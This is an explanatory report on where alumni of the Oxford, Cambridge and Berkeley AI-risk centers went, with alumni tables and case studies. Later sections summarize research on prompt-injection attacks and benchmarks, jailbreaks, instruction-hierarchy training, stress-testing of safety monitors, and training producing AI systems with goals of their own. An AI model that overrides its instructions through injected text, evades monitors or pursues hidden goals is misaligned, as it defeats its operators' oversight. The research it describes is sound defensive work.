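# Where the people of the academic AI-risk centers went: careers in AI labs, government and policy

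## The four centers and the ways people passed through them

Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley set up four research centers that became early places to work for people worried about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence. They were the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Some of their researchers studied existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Others worked on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, or on AI governance, the study and practice of the laws, policies, company rules and agreements that steer how people build and use AI.

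Many of these people have since left for government bodies, think tanks and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (here mainly Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). The journalist Tom Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that FHI "produced a generation of researchers and leaders" for all three kinds of organization. But a list of former staff with good jobs doesn't show whether a center prepared people for those jobs or picked able people who were already headed for them. Telling these apart depends on when each center opened, how much money and room it had, and what counts as having "been at" one.

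### Founding, money and size

FHI and CSER, the two older centers, opened before AI risk drew new funding and public attention between 2015 and 2017. CFI and CHAI opened during those years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 inside Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. For the first few years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. One of the three, Anders Sandberg (2024), reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that 60% of its funding up to 2016 came from Martin's school at Oxford, and that the rest was split evenly between the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Funding grew sharply after Bostrom's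 bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, and the European Research Council gave €2 million. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though FHI never spent a large part of the second sum, partly because of a hiring freeze. At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024.

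The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began in 2012. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, names its founders as the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn. A University of Cambridge job notice, *Director (Fixed term)*, gives the founding year as 2015, but CSER is older than CFI by either date. CSER studies nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI, so only some of its former staff belong in a history of AI careers. Its people page listed 18 staff in January 2025, ten of them in research posts.

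The position of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has been insecure. The Future of Life Institute's grant page, *University of Cambridge*, records $1 million for CSER and states that the institute's support paid for a full five-year director's post. The historian Matthew Connelly took up that post in July 2023 but was leaving for Columbia University by late 2024. CSER's notice for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered one year at first and made a permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's degree. That degree seems to have gone well enough. About 30 students from 14 countries graduated in July 2026, according to Feder, and the center plans to take its first PhD students in the autumn of 2027 under its present director, S. M. Amadae.

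CFI grew out of CSER. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, announced the new center in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015). The Leverhulme Trust granted it £10 million over ten years, with a hub at Cambridge and partner groups ("spokes") at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It opened in October 2016. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price, its first academic director, describes ten projects on subjects from value alignment to AI and democracy, most of them employing at least one postdoc. The center was still active in September 2026, a month before the tenth anniversary of its opening, and was seeking donors through its fundraising page, the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. That page lists spokes at Imperial and Berkeley but no longer at Oxford.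 Since November 2023, CFI, CSER and a third center have been part of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, according to the institute's *About* page.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016 in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Open Philanthropy was its main early funder. Russell also led the Berkeley branch of CFI. CHAI is still running, and in September 2026 its *Our People* page listed ten faculty members (several of them at other universities), seven research fellows and 21 graduate students. Unlike the other three centers, CHAI has been based from the start in a department that awards PhDs in computer science, the usual route into a lab's research staff.

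### What it means to have been at a center

Here, an alumnus is anyone who held a post, studentship, fellowship or internship at a center and has left. These roles involved very different experiences, so the table orders them from the strongest attachment to the weakest, judged by how much time and supervision the center could have given.

| Attachment | What it involves | An instance |
|---|---|---|
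| Salaried researcher | The center is the main employer, often for years | Stuart Armstrong, FHI |
| Supervised PhD student | The center's own faculty direct the thesis | Adam Gleave, CHAI, 2017–2023 |
| Postdoc | A research post of a few years after the doctorate | Karthika Mohan, CHAI, 2017–2021 |
| Fixed-term scholar | A paid place to explore, with an end date | FHI's two-year Research Scholars Programme |
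| Funded doctoral student | Money and company; the degree belongs to another department | Joar Skalse, FHI |
| Intern | One project, typically over a summer | Neel Nanda, CHAI |
| Associate | A formal link; the person works or studies mainly elsewhere | David Krueger, CSER and CHAI |
| Visitor | A short stay | Vincent Corruble, CHAI, summer 2019 |

The order of the table's middle rows is debatable, since a scholar who spent two years in FHI's offices may have gained more from the place than a postdoc who mostly worked alone. The bottom rows matter more because the largest groups are there. CHAI's page lists 22 alumni and 60 former interns. CFI's staff page from November 2025 lists roughly 40 associate fellows and marks only four of them as former research staff.

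Allan Dafoe's entry at CSER shows how counting affiliates can change a center's apparent success. Dafoe, a political scientist, came to FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program (later an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI) and afterwards joined Google DeepMind. CSER's page from January 2025 lists him as a research affiliate and mentions no post. Counting affiliates would therefore add a senior figure at a frontier lab to CSER's record, when he would otherwise count only toward FHI, which employed him. The page lists 26 such affiliates and 29 alumni, so including the affiliates nearly doubles the pool of people whose later jobs might be credited to the center. Excluding everyone with the title would also be wrong, because 20 of the 29 alumni have kept an affiliate title after years as paid staff.

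Internships raise a similar problem, complicated by timing. Before Nanda came to CHAI, he had already worked with a researcher at FHI and another at DeepMind. A tally that includes interns would attribute any later job he took at DeepMind to CHAI, although his contact with the company came first.

### Choosing, teaching and connecting

A center can affect a career by choosing the person, teaching them, or connecting them to employers and colleagues. Any of the three can lead to the same job at the same lab, so it is hard to tell from the job alone which one led to it.

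The selection effect is the part of alumni success that is due to whom a center admitted, not to what it did for them. Bostrom told Ough that he looked for "brainpower especially", along with a willingness to work where no clear method existed yet. People with those traits might have done well anywhere. Some had also already decided on the field when they arrived. Steven Wang, a research engineer at CHAI from 2018 to 2021, became interested in AI safety after reading a career guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. The best evidence of a selection effect would be in the application files. If applicants who narrowly missed a place went on to the same employers at about the same rate as those who narrowly got one, selection would explain most of the alumni success. Without those files, one can look at what people had done and said before they arrived.

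A student who learned from a center should take up a new question, write about it with a supervisor, and use the method in their next job. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is a fairly clear example. He began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, and his research turned toward AI safety while he was there. In 2016 he and his advisers, including Russell, described cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a setting in which a robot learns what a person values partly because the person is trying to teach it. A year later they analyzed an "off-switch game" and showed that a robot is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is unsure how much various outcomes are worth. Joint papers like these are about the best evidence of teaching that a public record offers, though some of the credit goes to his advisers and not to the center, which opened three years after he started.

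Connections leave a different kind of evidence, such as papers someone wrote with a lab's staff before the lab hired them, or several colleagues moving to one employer within a year or two. A former member's own account of who recommended them would be better still. People at the centers certainly had opportunities to make such connections. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, when his company DeepMind was newly founded. Pieter Abbeel, one of CHAI's faculty, was a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Sandberg prints a photograph of an AI safety discussion at FHI in January 2018 that shows Skalse, Shahar Avin of CSER, and Jan Leike, who went on to head alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The photograph proves that they met, but not that the meeting led to a job.

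Not all of these mechanisms follow the order of the table. Teaching takes time, so it is a more plausible explanation for a doctoral student's career than for a visitor's. An introduction takes only an afternoon, so even an intern or associate could benefit greatly from one, though hardly any of that benefit would appear on a staff page.

### Few other places to go

Before about 2018, very few employers paid people to think about the long-term risks of AI. Sandberg writes that academic funders preferred research with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home. FHI started with none of these, and in its early years its staff took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science to AI safety, and FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them. The labs were young or did not yet exist. OpenAI dates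 from December 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, and the UK government founded its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023.

The job market was small in 2015. In an announcement that December, Ó hÉigeartaigh could point job-seekers to about ten future postdocs at CFI, where research posts would mostly start in April 2017. He also listed FHI, one AI policy post at CSER, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on alignment. He hoped CFI would help make the field one where good people "can be expected to have lasting careers", which implies that in 2015 they could not expect this.

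This scarcity makes the early record hard to interpret. There were so few places to do the work that a large share of the first generation would have passed through one of these centers even if the centers had taught them nothing. But a person turned away in 2013, unlike one turned away in 2023, had almost nowhere else to do the work and might well have ended up in an unrelated field. Having a center on one's CV can therefore be stronger evidence of its influence in the earlier period, at least for people whom no lab would have hired at the time.

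It also meant that the centers drew on the same people. Ó hÉigeartaigh is the clearest example. He ran FHI's administration and, according to OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*, its research programs on emerging technologies and catastrophic risk modelling. He then became founding executive director of CSER, and Sandberg credits him with a large part in getting it started. While at CSER, he helped write the proposal that became CFI. He and Bostrom also led a joint Oxford–Cambridge center on AI strategy, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) mentions in passing.

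Researchers moved between the centers in much the same way, though less visibly. Owain Evans worked full-time on alignment at FHI and is now an affiliate of CHAI. Michael Cohen went from FHI to a postdoc at Berkeley, and Chris Cundy and Sören Mindermann each spent time at both. Krueger is a professor in Montreal and an affiliate of both CSER and CHAI. Adding up the four centers' lists would count several of these people twice, and none of the lists shows which center, if any, made the difference to a person's career.

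## What Berkeley's alumni list shows

In September 2026 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) listed 22 alumni, with each person's former role there and current position. Fifteen had been PhD students, three had been postdocs or research fellows, and two had been engineers. The other two were an undergraduate and the director of partnerships.

| Destination on CHAI's list | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
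| Frontier labs | 5 | Michael Dennis, Rohin Shah and Alex Turner (Google DeepMind); Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI) |
| Other research groups at Google and Meta | 2 | Cody Wild (Google), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
| University faculty | 5 | Erdem Biyik, Jaime Fernandez Fisac, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Karthika Mohan, Dorsa Sadigh |
| AI-safety nonprofits | 5 | Lawrence Chan, Daniel Filan, Vael Gates, Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks |
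| Further study | 3 | Caroline Jeanmaire, George Matheos, Steven Wang |
| Other companies | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Thanard Kurutach |

Nine of the ten people at frontier labs and safety nonprofits had been PhD students. The exception is Turner, who was a research fellow.

Nobody on the list works at Anthropic or in government. Jeanmaire, who is studying public policy at Oxford, comes closest to government. CHAI seems to have dealt with governments mostly through its founder. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) lists a meeting at Downing Street and meetings with the staff of three US senators between January and April of that year.

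### Old entries and missing people

Some entries are out of date. CHAI still lists Turner at Google DeepMind. In May 2026, he was a research scientist there and was publicly criticizing Google's AI deal with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes how he tried to stop the deal from inside the company and then resigned. The *Team Shard* page of MATS, a program that pairs new AI-safety researchers with experienced mentors, now lists him as an independent researcher. Wang's entry ends with a master's degree that he finished in 2023, so he has probably moved on from further study too.

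CHAI has also left off several people who belong on the list. It lists Erik Jenner as a current PhD student, but he joined Google DeepMind in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner* page. It lists Johannes Treutlein as a first-year PhD student, but he has worked at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* page. He works on alignment stress-testing, which means looking for ways the company's safety methods could fail. He may still be enrolled at Berkeley, but he counts as someone from CHAI who went to Anthropic.

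Scott Emmons finished his doctorate at CHAI under Russell and is now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, according to Foresight Institute's *Scott Emmons* page. CHAI lists him as an affiliate, along with Rosie Campbell, a former assistant director who went to OpenAI and is now managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the welfare of AI systems. Andrea Bajcsy is not on CHAI's page, though Russell's 2023 report lists her as a new graduate with a professorship at Carnegie Mellon University.

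Adding these five people and correcting Turner's entry gives 27 alumni. Seven work at frontier labs: four at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Six are professors, six work at nonprofits and Turner is independent, while the other groups stay the same size. The share at frontier labs rises only from 23% to 26% because Turner's departure offsets one of the three additions. Including Turner and Campbell, at least nine of the 27, or a third, have worked at a frontier lab at some point.

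The true number of alumni is probably higher than 27. Seven of the students CHAI lists as current started in 2019 or 2020. No one on the alumni list with full dates took more than seven years to finish a doctorate, so some of those seven have probably left by now.

The 60 former interns are harder to trace, because CHAI seems to have left most of their entries as they were at the time of the internship. Neel Nanda's entry still describes the year after he graduated in 2020, and Stephen Casper's and Eric Michaud's still describe them as undergraduates. The author list of Chughtai, Batson and colleagues (2025) places Nanda at Google DeepMind and the other two at MIT. Matthew Rahtz's entry mentions a job at DeepMind and Beth Barnes's mentions one at OpenAI, but neither has a date. Former interns who publish on AI are also much easier to find than those who left the field, so counting only the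 ones who can be found this way would make the center's record look better than it is.

### Later leavers went to labs more often

CHAI's notices suggest that destinations changed over time. In September 2021, CHAI (2021) announced new roles for five people, none of them at a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit. Mohan and Hadfield-Menell became professors, Kurutach joined the self-driving car company Cruise, Wild joined Google Research, and Wang began a master's degree in Zurich. Of the four new PhDs in Russell's May 2023 report, Dennis went to DeepMind, Gleave to FAR.AI (a safety nonprofit he founded), Bajcsy to Carnegie Mellon, and Paria Rashidinejad to a postdoc in Berkeley's AI lab.

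The alumni list shows the same trend. It gives a leaving date for 20 people. Of the 11 who left by 2021, only Shah is at a frontier lab, whereas four of the nine who left later (Turner, Dennis, Toyer and Watkins) went to one. Adding Bajcsy, Jenner and Treutlein makes the later figure six of 12.

The numbers are small, and the job market may have changed more than the center did. Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and Russell's report describes a "competitive sprint" among technology companies after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Those who left earlier also included roboticists who had started their doctorates before CHAI existed and for whom a job at a university or car company was a natural next step.

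### Supervisors, interns and engineers

Many of CHAI's PhD students had more than one supervisor. Hadfield-Menell's advisers were Russell, Abbeel and the roboticist Anca Dragan, who now also directs AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Russell and Dragan advised Chan, and Russell and Abbeel advised Kurutach.

One product of this arrangement was a new approach to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the teaching problem that Hadfield-Menell and his advisers had described. Earlier solutions assumed that the human and the robot were perfectly rational and could agree in advance on how to coordinate. Fisac, who worked on collision avoidance for robots, Gates, a cognitive scientist, and Hadfield-Menell replaced those assumptions with models of how people actually reason. Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths guided the work. In the new version, the person chooses instructive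 actions, and the robot interprets them as the actions of a teacher who sometimes makes mistakes. The students' results suggested that this makes the robot a more competent collaborator. The shared center plausibly explains why a control engineer, a cognitive scientist and a computer scientist worked on one problem, though Dragan and Griffiths could also have arranged the collaboration themselves.

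PhD students did much of the teaching of interns. Of the 60 former interns' entries, nine mention working with Gleave and seven mention Emmons, both of whom were doctoral students. Nanda and Casper worked with Filan on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Jenner first came to CHAI as an intern under Gleave, then became a PhD student and supervised an intern, Leon Lang, with Emmons. Supervising interns gave the doctoral students practice in running small projects, which is useful for a lab job or for starting an organization.

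The internship also worked as a trial period. At least six interns came back for longer: Jenner, Treutlein, Julian Yocum and Michelle Li as PhD students, Turner as a research fellow and Wang as an engineer. The effect of CHAI's teaching is especially hard to separate from the effect of its selection for these six, because the center had watched them work before offering them a place.

CHAI hired Wang and Wild as research engineers from 2018 to 2021. Wild had been a data scientist in industry, building models to detect malicious files. Wang had already worked with Dragan and Fisac as a Berkeley undergraduate. Engineers wrote code that several projects could share. Russell's report lists a 2022 paper on *imitation*, a software library for training systems to copy demonstrated behavior. Its ten authors include Wang; Gleave, the founder of a nonprofit; and Toyer, Jenner and Emmons, who later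 worked at frontier labs.

### Who came for safety

CHAI launched in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The alumni list gives a starting year for 13 of its 15 PhD students. Five had started at Berkeley by 2015, and three more started in 2016, having presumably applied before the launch. So most of these students can't have chosen Berkeley because of CHAI, although some may have chosen it because of Russell.

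Jenner and Treutlein are the clearest examples of people who came to Berkeley to work on AI safety. Both began their doctorates in 2022 with Russell as their adviser. The Future of Life Institute describes Jenner as an incoming student who already wanted to align "even very powerful AI systems with human values", and its page on Treutlein describes similar aims. Both also had Open Philanthropy fellowships, so another funder had judged them promising before their doctorates began.

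Treutlein's path also shows how several programs can claim the same person. He interned at CHAI, joined MATS in the summer of 2022, and then started his doctorate. His mentor at MATS was Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI and now at Anthropic. Treutlein writes that the program "worked as a matchmaker between Evan Hubinger and me". MATS has an interest in publishing such testimonials on its website, but this one is more direct evidence of an introduction than anything on CHAI's page. Hubinger may have had more to do with Treutlein's move to Anthropic than Berkeley did.

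Other students, including Hadfield-Menell and Shah, changed direction after they arrived. Shah had begun a doctorate on program synthesis and joined CHAI in his fourth year. Dennis came from theoretical computer science. The center or its professors could have made a large difference for people like these, since their earlier work doesn't suggest they were headed for alignment.

Still others seem to be on the list mainly because of who their advisers were. Sadigh worked on human-robot interaction and finished in 2017, about a year after CHAI opened. Kurutach wrote a thesis on planning and went to work on self-driving cars. Watkins's advisers were Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, who is not on CHAI's faculty. Her interest in better ways for humans to supervise AI agents fits CHAI's mission, but she could have pursued it in Abbeel's group without the center.

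Joshua Achiam is missing from the list, which makes its boundary look arbitrary. Abbeel was one of his advisers too, and his dissertation was on exploration and safety in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Achiam says in *About Me* that he worked primarily on AI safety at OpenAI, then headed its mission alignment work, and became its chief futurist in February 2026. He would be the third OpenAI employee on the list, and the most senior, if CHAI counted everyone its faculty had advised on safety. Counting only Russell's students would exclude Watkins.

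### What they took with them

Toyer studied prompt injection at Berkeley and continued that work at OpenAI. In a prompt injection attack, someone inserts text into an AI system's input to override the instructions of the people who set it up. As an undergraduate in Australia, Toyer had worked on topics such as estimating human poses from video. He did his doctorate under Russell from 2018 to 2024, and in that time he worked on *Tensor Trust* (2023), an online game about prompt injection. Players wrote instructions to protect a simulated account, and other players tried to get the model to give them access. The researchers turned the players' attacks into two benchmarks and found that many attacks also worked on other models and that some of the strategies worked on real applications.

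At OpenAI, Toyer worked on the same weakness with different methods. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), Guo, Ceron Uribe and 11 colleagues, including Toyer, trained models to follow an order of trust when instructions conflict. The system's own rules come first, then those of the developer, the user and any outside tools. They fine-tuned GPT-5-Mini on examples of these conflicts, and its average score across 16 tests of this ability rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, while unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Toyer began working on the subject as a student and continued in his job, which is fairly good evidence of teaching. But he is one of many authors, and prompt injection matters to every company that sells AI agents, so OpenAI would surely have worked on it without him.

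Watkins left Berkeley for OpenAI in the same year as Toyer. They and Emmons had worked with an intern, Qingyuan Lu, on a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The three senior researchers now work at frontier labs. Connections may have played a part, but there is no public account of whether Toyer or Watkins recommended the other.

Jenner's work has stuck even more closely to one theme, checking what an AI system is doing when its final output isn't enough to tell. As an intern, he tried to make reward functions, the rules that score a system's behavior during training, easier for humans to interpret. During his doctorate he stress-tested "white-box" monitors, which look for signs of trouble inside a model instead of in its answers. At Google DeepMind he has worked on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. CHAI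 gave him time and colleagues to develop this skill, but he had chosen alignment before his doctorate began.

Dennis helped develop unsupervised environment design, in which a program builds complex, challenging worlds for an AI agent to train in. The aim is for the agent to learn efficiently and cope with situations it never met in training. This is useful for safety, but just as useful to a lab that only wants more capable agents. His move to Google DeepMind is therefore weaker evidence of CHAI's influence on safety than Jenner's is.

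Turner arrived with more of his own ideas. He was a PhD student at Oregon State University when he interned at CHAI, and he had already proposed a way to limit an AI agent's side effects by penalizing it for changing its ability to do other tasks. He returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022. He says he switched from theory to experiments at the end of that year partly because Andrew Critch, a research scientist at CHAI, persuaded him that arguing on the internet was not very productive. First-hand reports of someone at a center changing a researcher's direction are rare.

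The experiments led to steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a neural network's internal activity while it runs to change its behavior. Turner and his collaborators first used this method on a network that had learned to solve mazes, then used it to change what a language model wrote. MATS's *Alex Turner* page lists this work among the results of his mentoring there, so he had a fellowship from CHAI and junior collaborators from MATS. By November 2023 he was at Google DeepMind, where he later worked on training models to behave consistently when irrelevant details of a prompt change.

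Turner stayed at Google DeepMind for less than three years. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes a campaign that began over Google's sales of cloud services to immigration enforcement and widened to the military contract. During the campaign, he also took his concerns to Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference. He was thus still drawing on his Berkeley connection after his fellowship ended, in this case to oppose the lab where he worked.

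Hadfield-Menell instead pursued his question at a university. His thesis treated alignment as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interests. He kept working with his old advisers after he left. Russell's report includes a 2022 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan and the PhD student Micah Carroll on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online. Hadfield-Menell's earlier work was on how a machine could learn what a person wants. The 2022 paper proposed ways to estimate how recommender systems can change what people want, and to penalize those changes.

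As a professor at MIT, he also trains people who come from CHAI or go on to it. Casper, the former CHAI intern, became his PhD student, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* page. Yocum studied under him at MIT and then started a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. Similarly, Biyik did his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford, then went to CHAI as a postdoc under Russell and Dragan, and later took a faculty post at the University of Southern California.

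## What FHI's training programs recorded

FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty but worked largely on questions outside philosophy, so, unlike CHAI, it created its own training programs. Between 2018 and 2020 it started a two-year salaried post for early-career researchers, scholarships for doctoral students across Oxford, and a summer fellowship. Its staff reported how many people applied and how many got in, and FHI published where its first scholars were going next.

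### How people got in

FHI's job advertisements attracted plenty of interest, but Sandberg recalls that candidates often seemed too narrowly focused and not interested enough in linking their research to other people's. FHI responded with the Research Scholars Programme, which the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt led from 2018. It paid scholars for two years and let them choose their own projects, which could be research, software, advice to governments or a new institution, as long as they put long-term consequences first when choosing. FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* page recommends the programme to people with many ideas who want time to explore before committing to a doctorate. It advises anyone who already has a clear research question to consider a PhD with experts in the subject instead.

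In the 2020 round, applicants listed questions they were curious about and projects they thought would be valuable. They described two projects in more detail, including their biggest worries about each. Those who passed this stage did a trial task and then an interview. FHI required no particular degree, but it looked for curiosity across disciplines, initiative, and a habit of thinking about scale and long-term impact. In *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, the program's project manager, Rose Hadshar (2020), named two faults that had caused otherwise good applications to fail. Some applicants described the value of their ideas too narrowly and left out the long term, and others sounded overconfident. The program therefore favored people who already thought somewhat as FHI did, and scholars' later careers in the field partly reflect this selection.

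Hadshar also gave the intake figures, all of them approximate on the applicants' side.

| Program | Applications | People who started | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scholars, first cohort | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research scholars, second cohort | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Summer fellowship, 2019 | 90 | 11 | 12% |
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | 300 | 27 | 9% |

A few people turned down offers from the scholars program, so the share of applicants who received an offer was slightly higher than the share who joined. Roughly 380 applications to the first two cohorts didn't lead to a place, and FHI doesn't seem to have published anything about what those applicants did next.

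Hadshar recalled that just under half of the successful applicants had been unknown to everyone on FHI's selection committee, and that she had spoken only once with about half of the others. Applicants the committee didn't know could still have experience in the field. One member of the first cohort knew none of the other eight even moderately well, but had worked since 2016 for an organization in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

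By 2020 the program offered scholars optional structure. They could do up to four supervised six-week projects a year, and in their second year they took on a larger project lasting three to six months. They met with a personal adviser every two weeks and reviewed their work each quarter with an advisory board they had chosen, which was better suited to advising them than to ranking them. FHI expected scholars to benefit more from their surroundings than from this structure, and it put effort into shared lunches, seminars and introductions to possible collaborators.

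FHI offered up to eight doctoral scholarships to students starting in 2019–20, according to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* page. Applicants first had to win a place in an ordinary Oxford department, and FHI then invited recommended candidates to apply to it as well. Winners received full funding, office space at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme. Sandberg mentions students in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. Since all of them already had an offer from Oxford, some could probably have done a doctorate there with other funding, so FHI may have had more effect on what they studied and whom they met than on whether they became researchers.

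The summer fellowship was much shorter. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Summer Research Fellowship* page describes six weeks of work on one project, with a research scholar as mentor and an article or something similar at the end. FHI held its first one remotely in 2020. *EA Organization Updates* (2020) counts 26 participants, while Hadshar counts 27. Hadshar and the research scholar Max Daniel also directed the 2019 fellowship, but it belonged to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that shared FHI's offices, so its 11 fellows probably shouldn't be credited to FHI.

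### The first ten scholars to leave

Ten research scholars left in 2020. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight, and the other two preferred to keep theirs private. The first cohort had only nine members, so at least one of the ten presumably came from the second cohort and left early, as FHI allowed.

| Scholar | Next step in 2020 | Latest post found |
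|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at a Washington think tank | AI policy researcher (August 2025) |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoc at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | Inria, France (February 2026) |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, alongside her doctorate | Head of biosecurity policy at a UK think tank (undated) |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | None |
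| Max Daniel | Project manager of the scholars program at FHI | None |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a doctorate at Oxford in autonomous systems | None |
| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant | None |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | None |

None of the eight is known to have gone to a frontier lab, though either of the two whose plans were private may have. Three stayed at FHI. The closest link to a lab was Bajgar's funding, which came partly from DeepMind. DeepMind and OpenAI were already employing safety researchers, so if the program led to jobs at the labs, it did not yet do so directly.

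The table is less informative about later posts because it lacks them for five of the eight people. Acharya, Prunkl and Nelson all went into policy or ethics, where employers tend to publish staff biographies. Van Merwijk and Bajgar, whose later posts are missing, were doing technical work and would have been more likely recruits for a lab. Van Merwijk had already co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) with Hubinger, who is now at Anthropic. The paper is about how training might produce an AI system that pursues a goal of its own. Between zero and five of the eight could be at frontier labs today.

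Acharya went to work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had already spent a summer there and co-written an analysis of the Chinese government's spending on AI research, according to CSET's *Ashwin Acharya*. That summer is a more obvious explanation for the job than anything he learned at FHI, but he may well have spent it at CSET during his two years at FHI, since CSET opened in early 2019, a few months after the first scholars started. If so, FHI's willingness to let scholars spend time elsewhere helped him find his next employer. He has since worked with the research organization RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, according to AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya*.

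Prunkl moved into AI ethics and governance from another field. Her degrees are in physics and philosophy, including a master's in the philosophy of physics, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. While at FHI she co-wrote a paper on how to classify AI policy questions and a guide to the statements about social impact that a leading machine-learning conference had begun to require. She then went to Oxford's ethics institute and later became an assistant professor at Utrecht, working on the ethics and governance of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists her as one of its two lead writers, based at the French research institute Inria. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Among the eight, Prunkl's path is the best evidence that the program could help someone enter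 a new field, though she may have decided to change fields before she applied.

Before FHI, Nelson had worked in Australia as a doctor in biosecurity and communicable disease, and had advised bodies in Geneva and Washington. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks to the UK, announced her appointment in *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. In 2021 it had published *Future Proof*, a report on the country's resilience that she wrote with several of its staff and with colleagues from FHI. Her career is in biosecurity rather than AI, and FHI may have helped her more by putting her in touch with an employer than by teaching her.

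### What the scholars said about it

Hadshar published comments from about 11 of the 19 scholars in August 2020, shortly before the first group left. Most of the praise was for the freedom and the people. Scholars could pursue whatever they judged most important, take time to improve their health or research skills, and join conversations that changed their projects. One got established in a new field with FHI's money and support and called the program "the best career decision I could have made at the time." Another said they had met a dozen of their favorite people through it.

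Many of the complaints were about the same freedom. A scholar with a master's in mathematics had expected to cope well because they had done independent research before. But in mathematics a supervisor had suggested which theorem to prove, and the scholar could tell for certain whether a proof worked. At FHI the scholar could use any method from any discipline and often couldn't tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going fast enough. Others found it hard to keep talks, seminars and reading groups from taking time away from their own projects.

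Few senior people were available to help with specialized questions. A philosopher felt isolated and wanted more guidance from experienced colleagues in philosophy, and a scholar from another field reported the same problem. One respondent, who was noticeably older or more experienced than some of the others, took time to get used to how heavily everyone weighed consequences. Another had given fewer talks and gone to fewer conferences than in the previous two years at a different organization. This is some evidence against the idea that FHI helped people mainly by connecting them, since at least one scholar seems to have had fewer contacts outside it.

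These comments suggest that the program was less like an apprenticeship than a CHAI doctorate was. Some scholars did work closely with senior staff. Ough reports that two scholars helped the alignment researcher Owain Evans create a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, which major developers still use. Others mainly got time, a salary and talented colleagues. One said the program had done more for personal growth and "soft skills" than for career or altruistic impact.

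The complaints are probably more reliable than the praise. Hadshar collected the comments while recruiting a third cohort, and she left out some of her questions. The respondents were current scholars, so they had reason to be polite, and those who liked the program may have been more willing to answer. She warned that the sample probably wasn't representative. Criticism that appears despite all this is likely to be sincere, but the comments aren't a reliable measure of how common each problem was.

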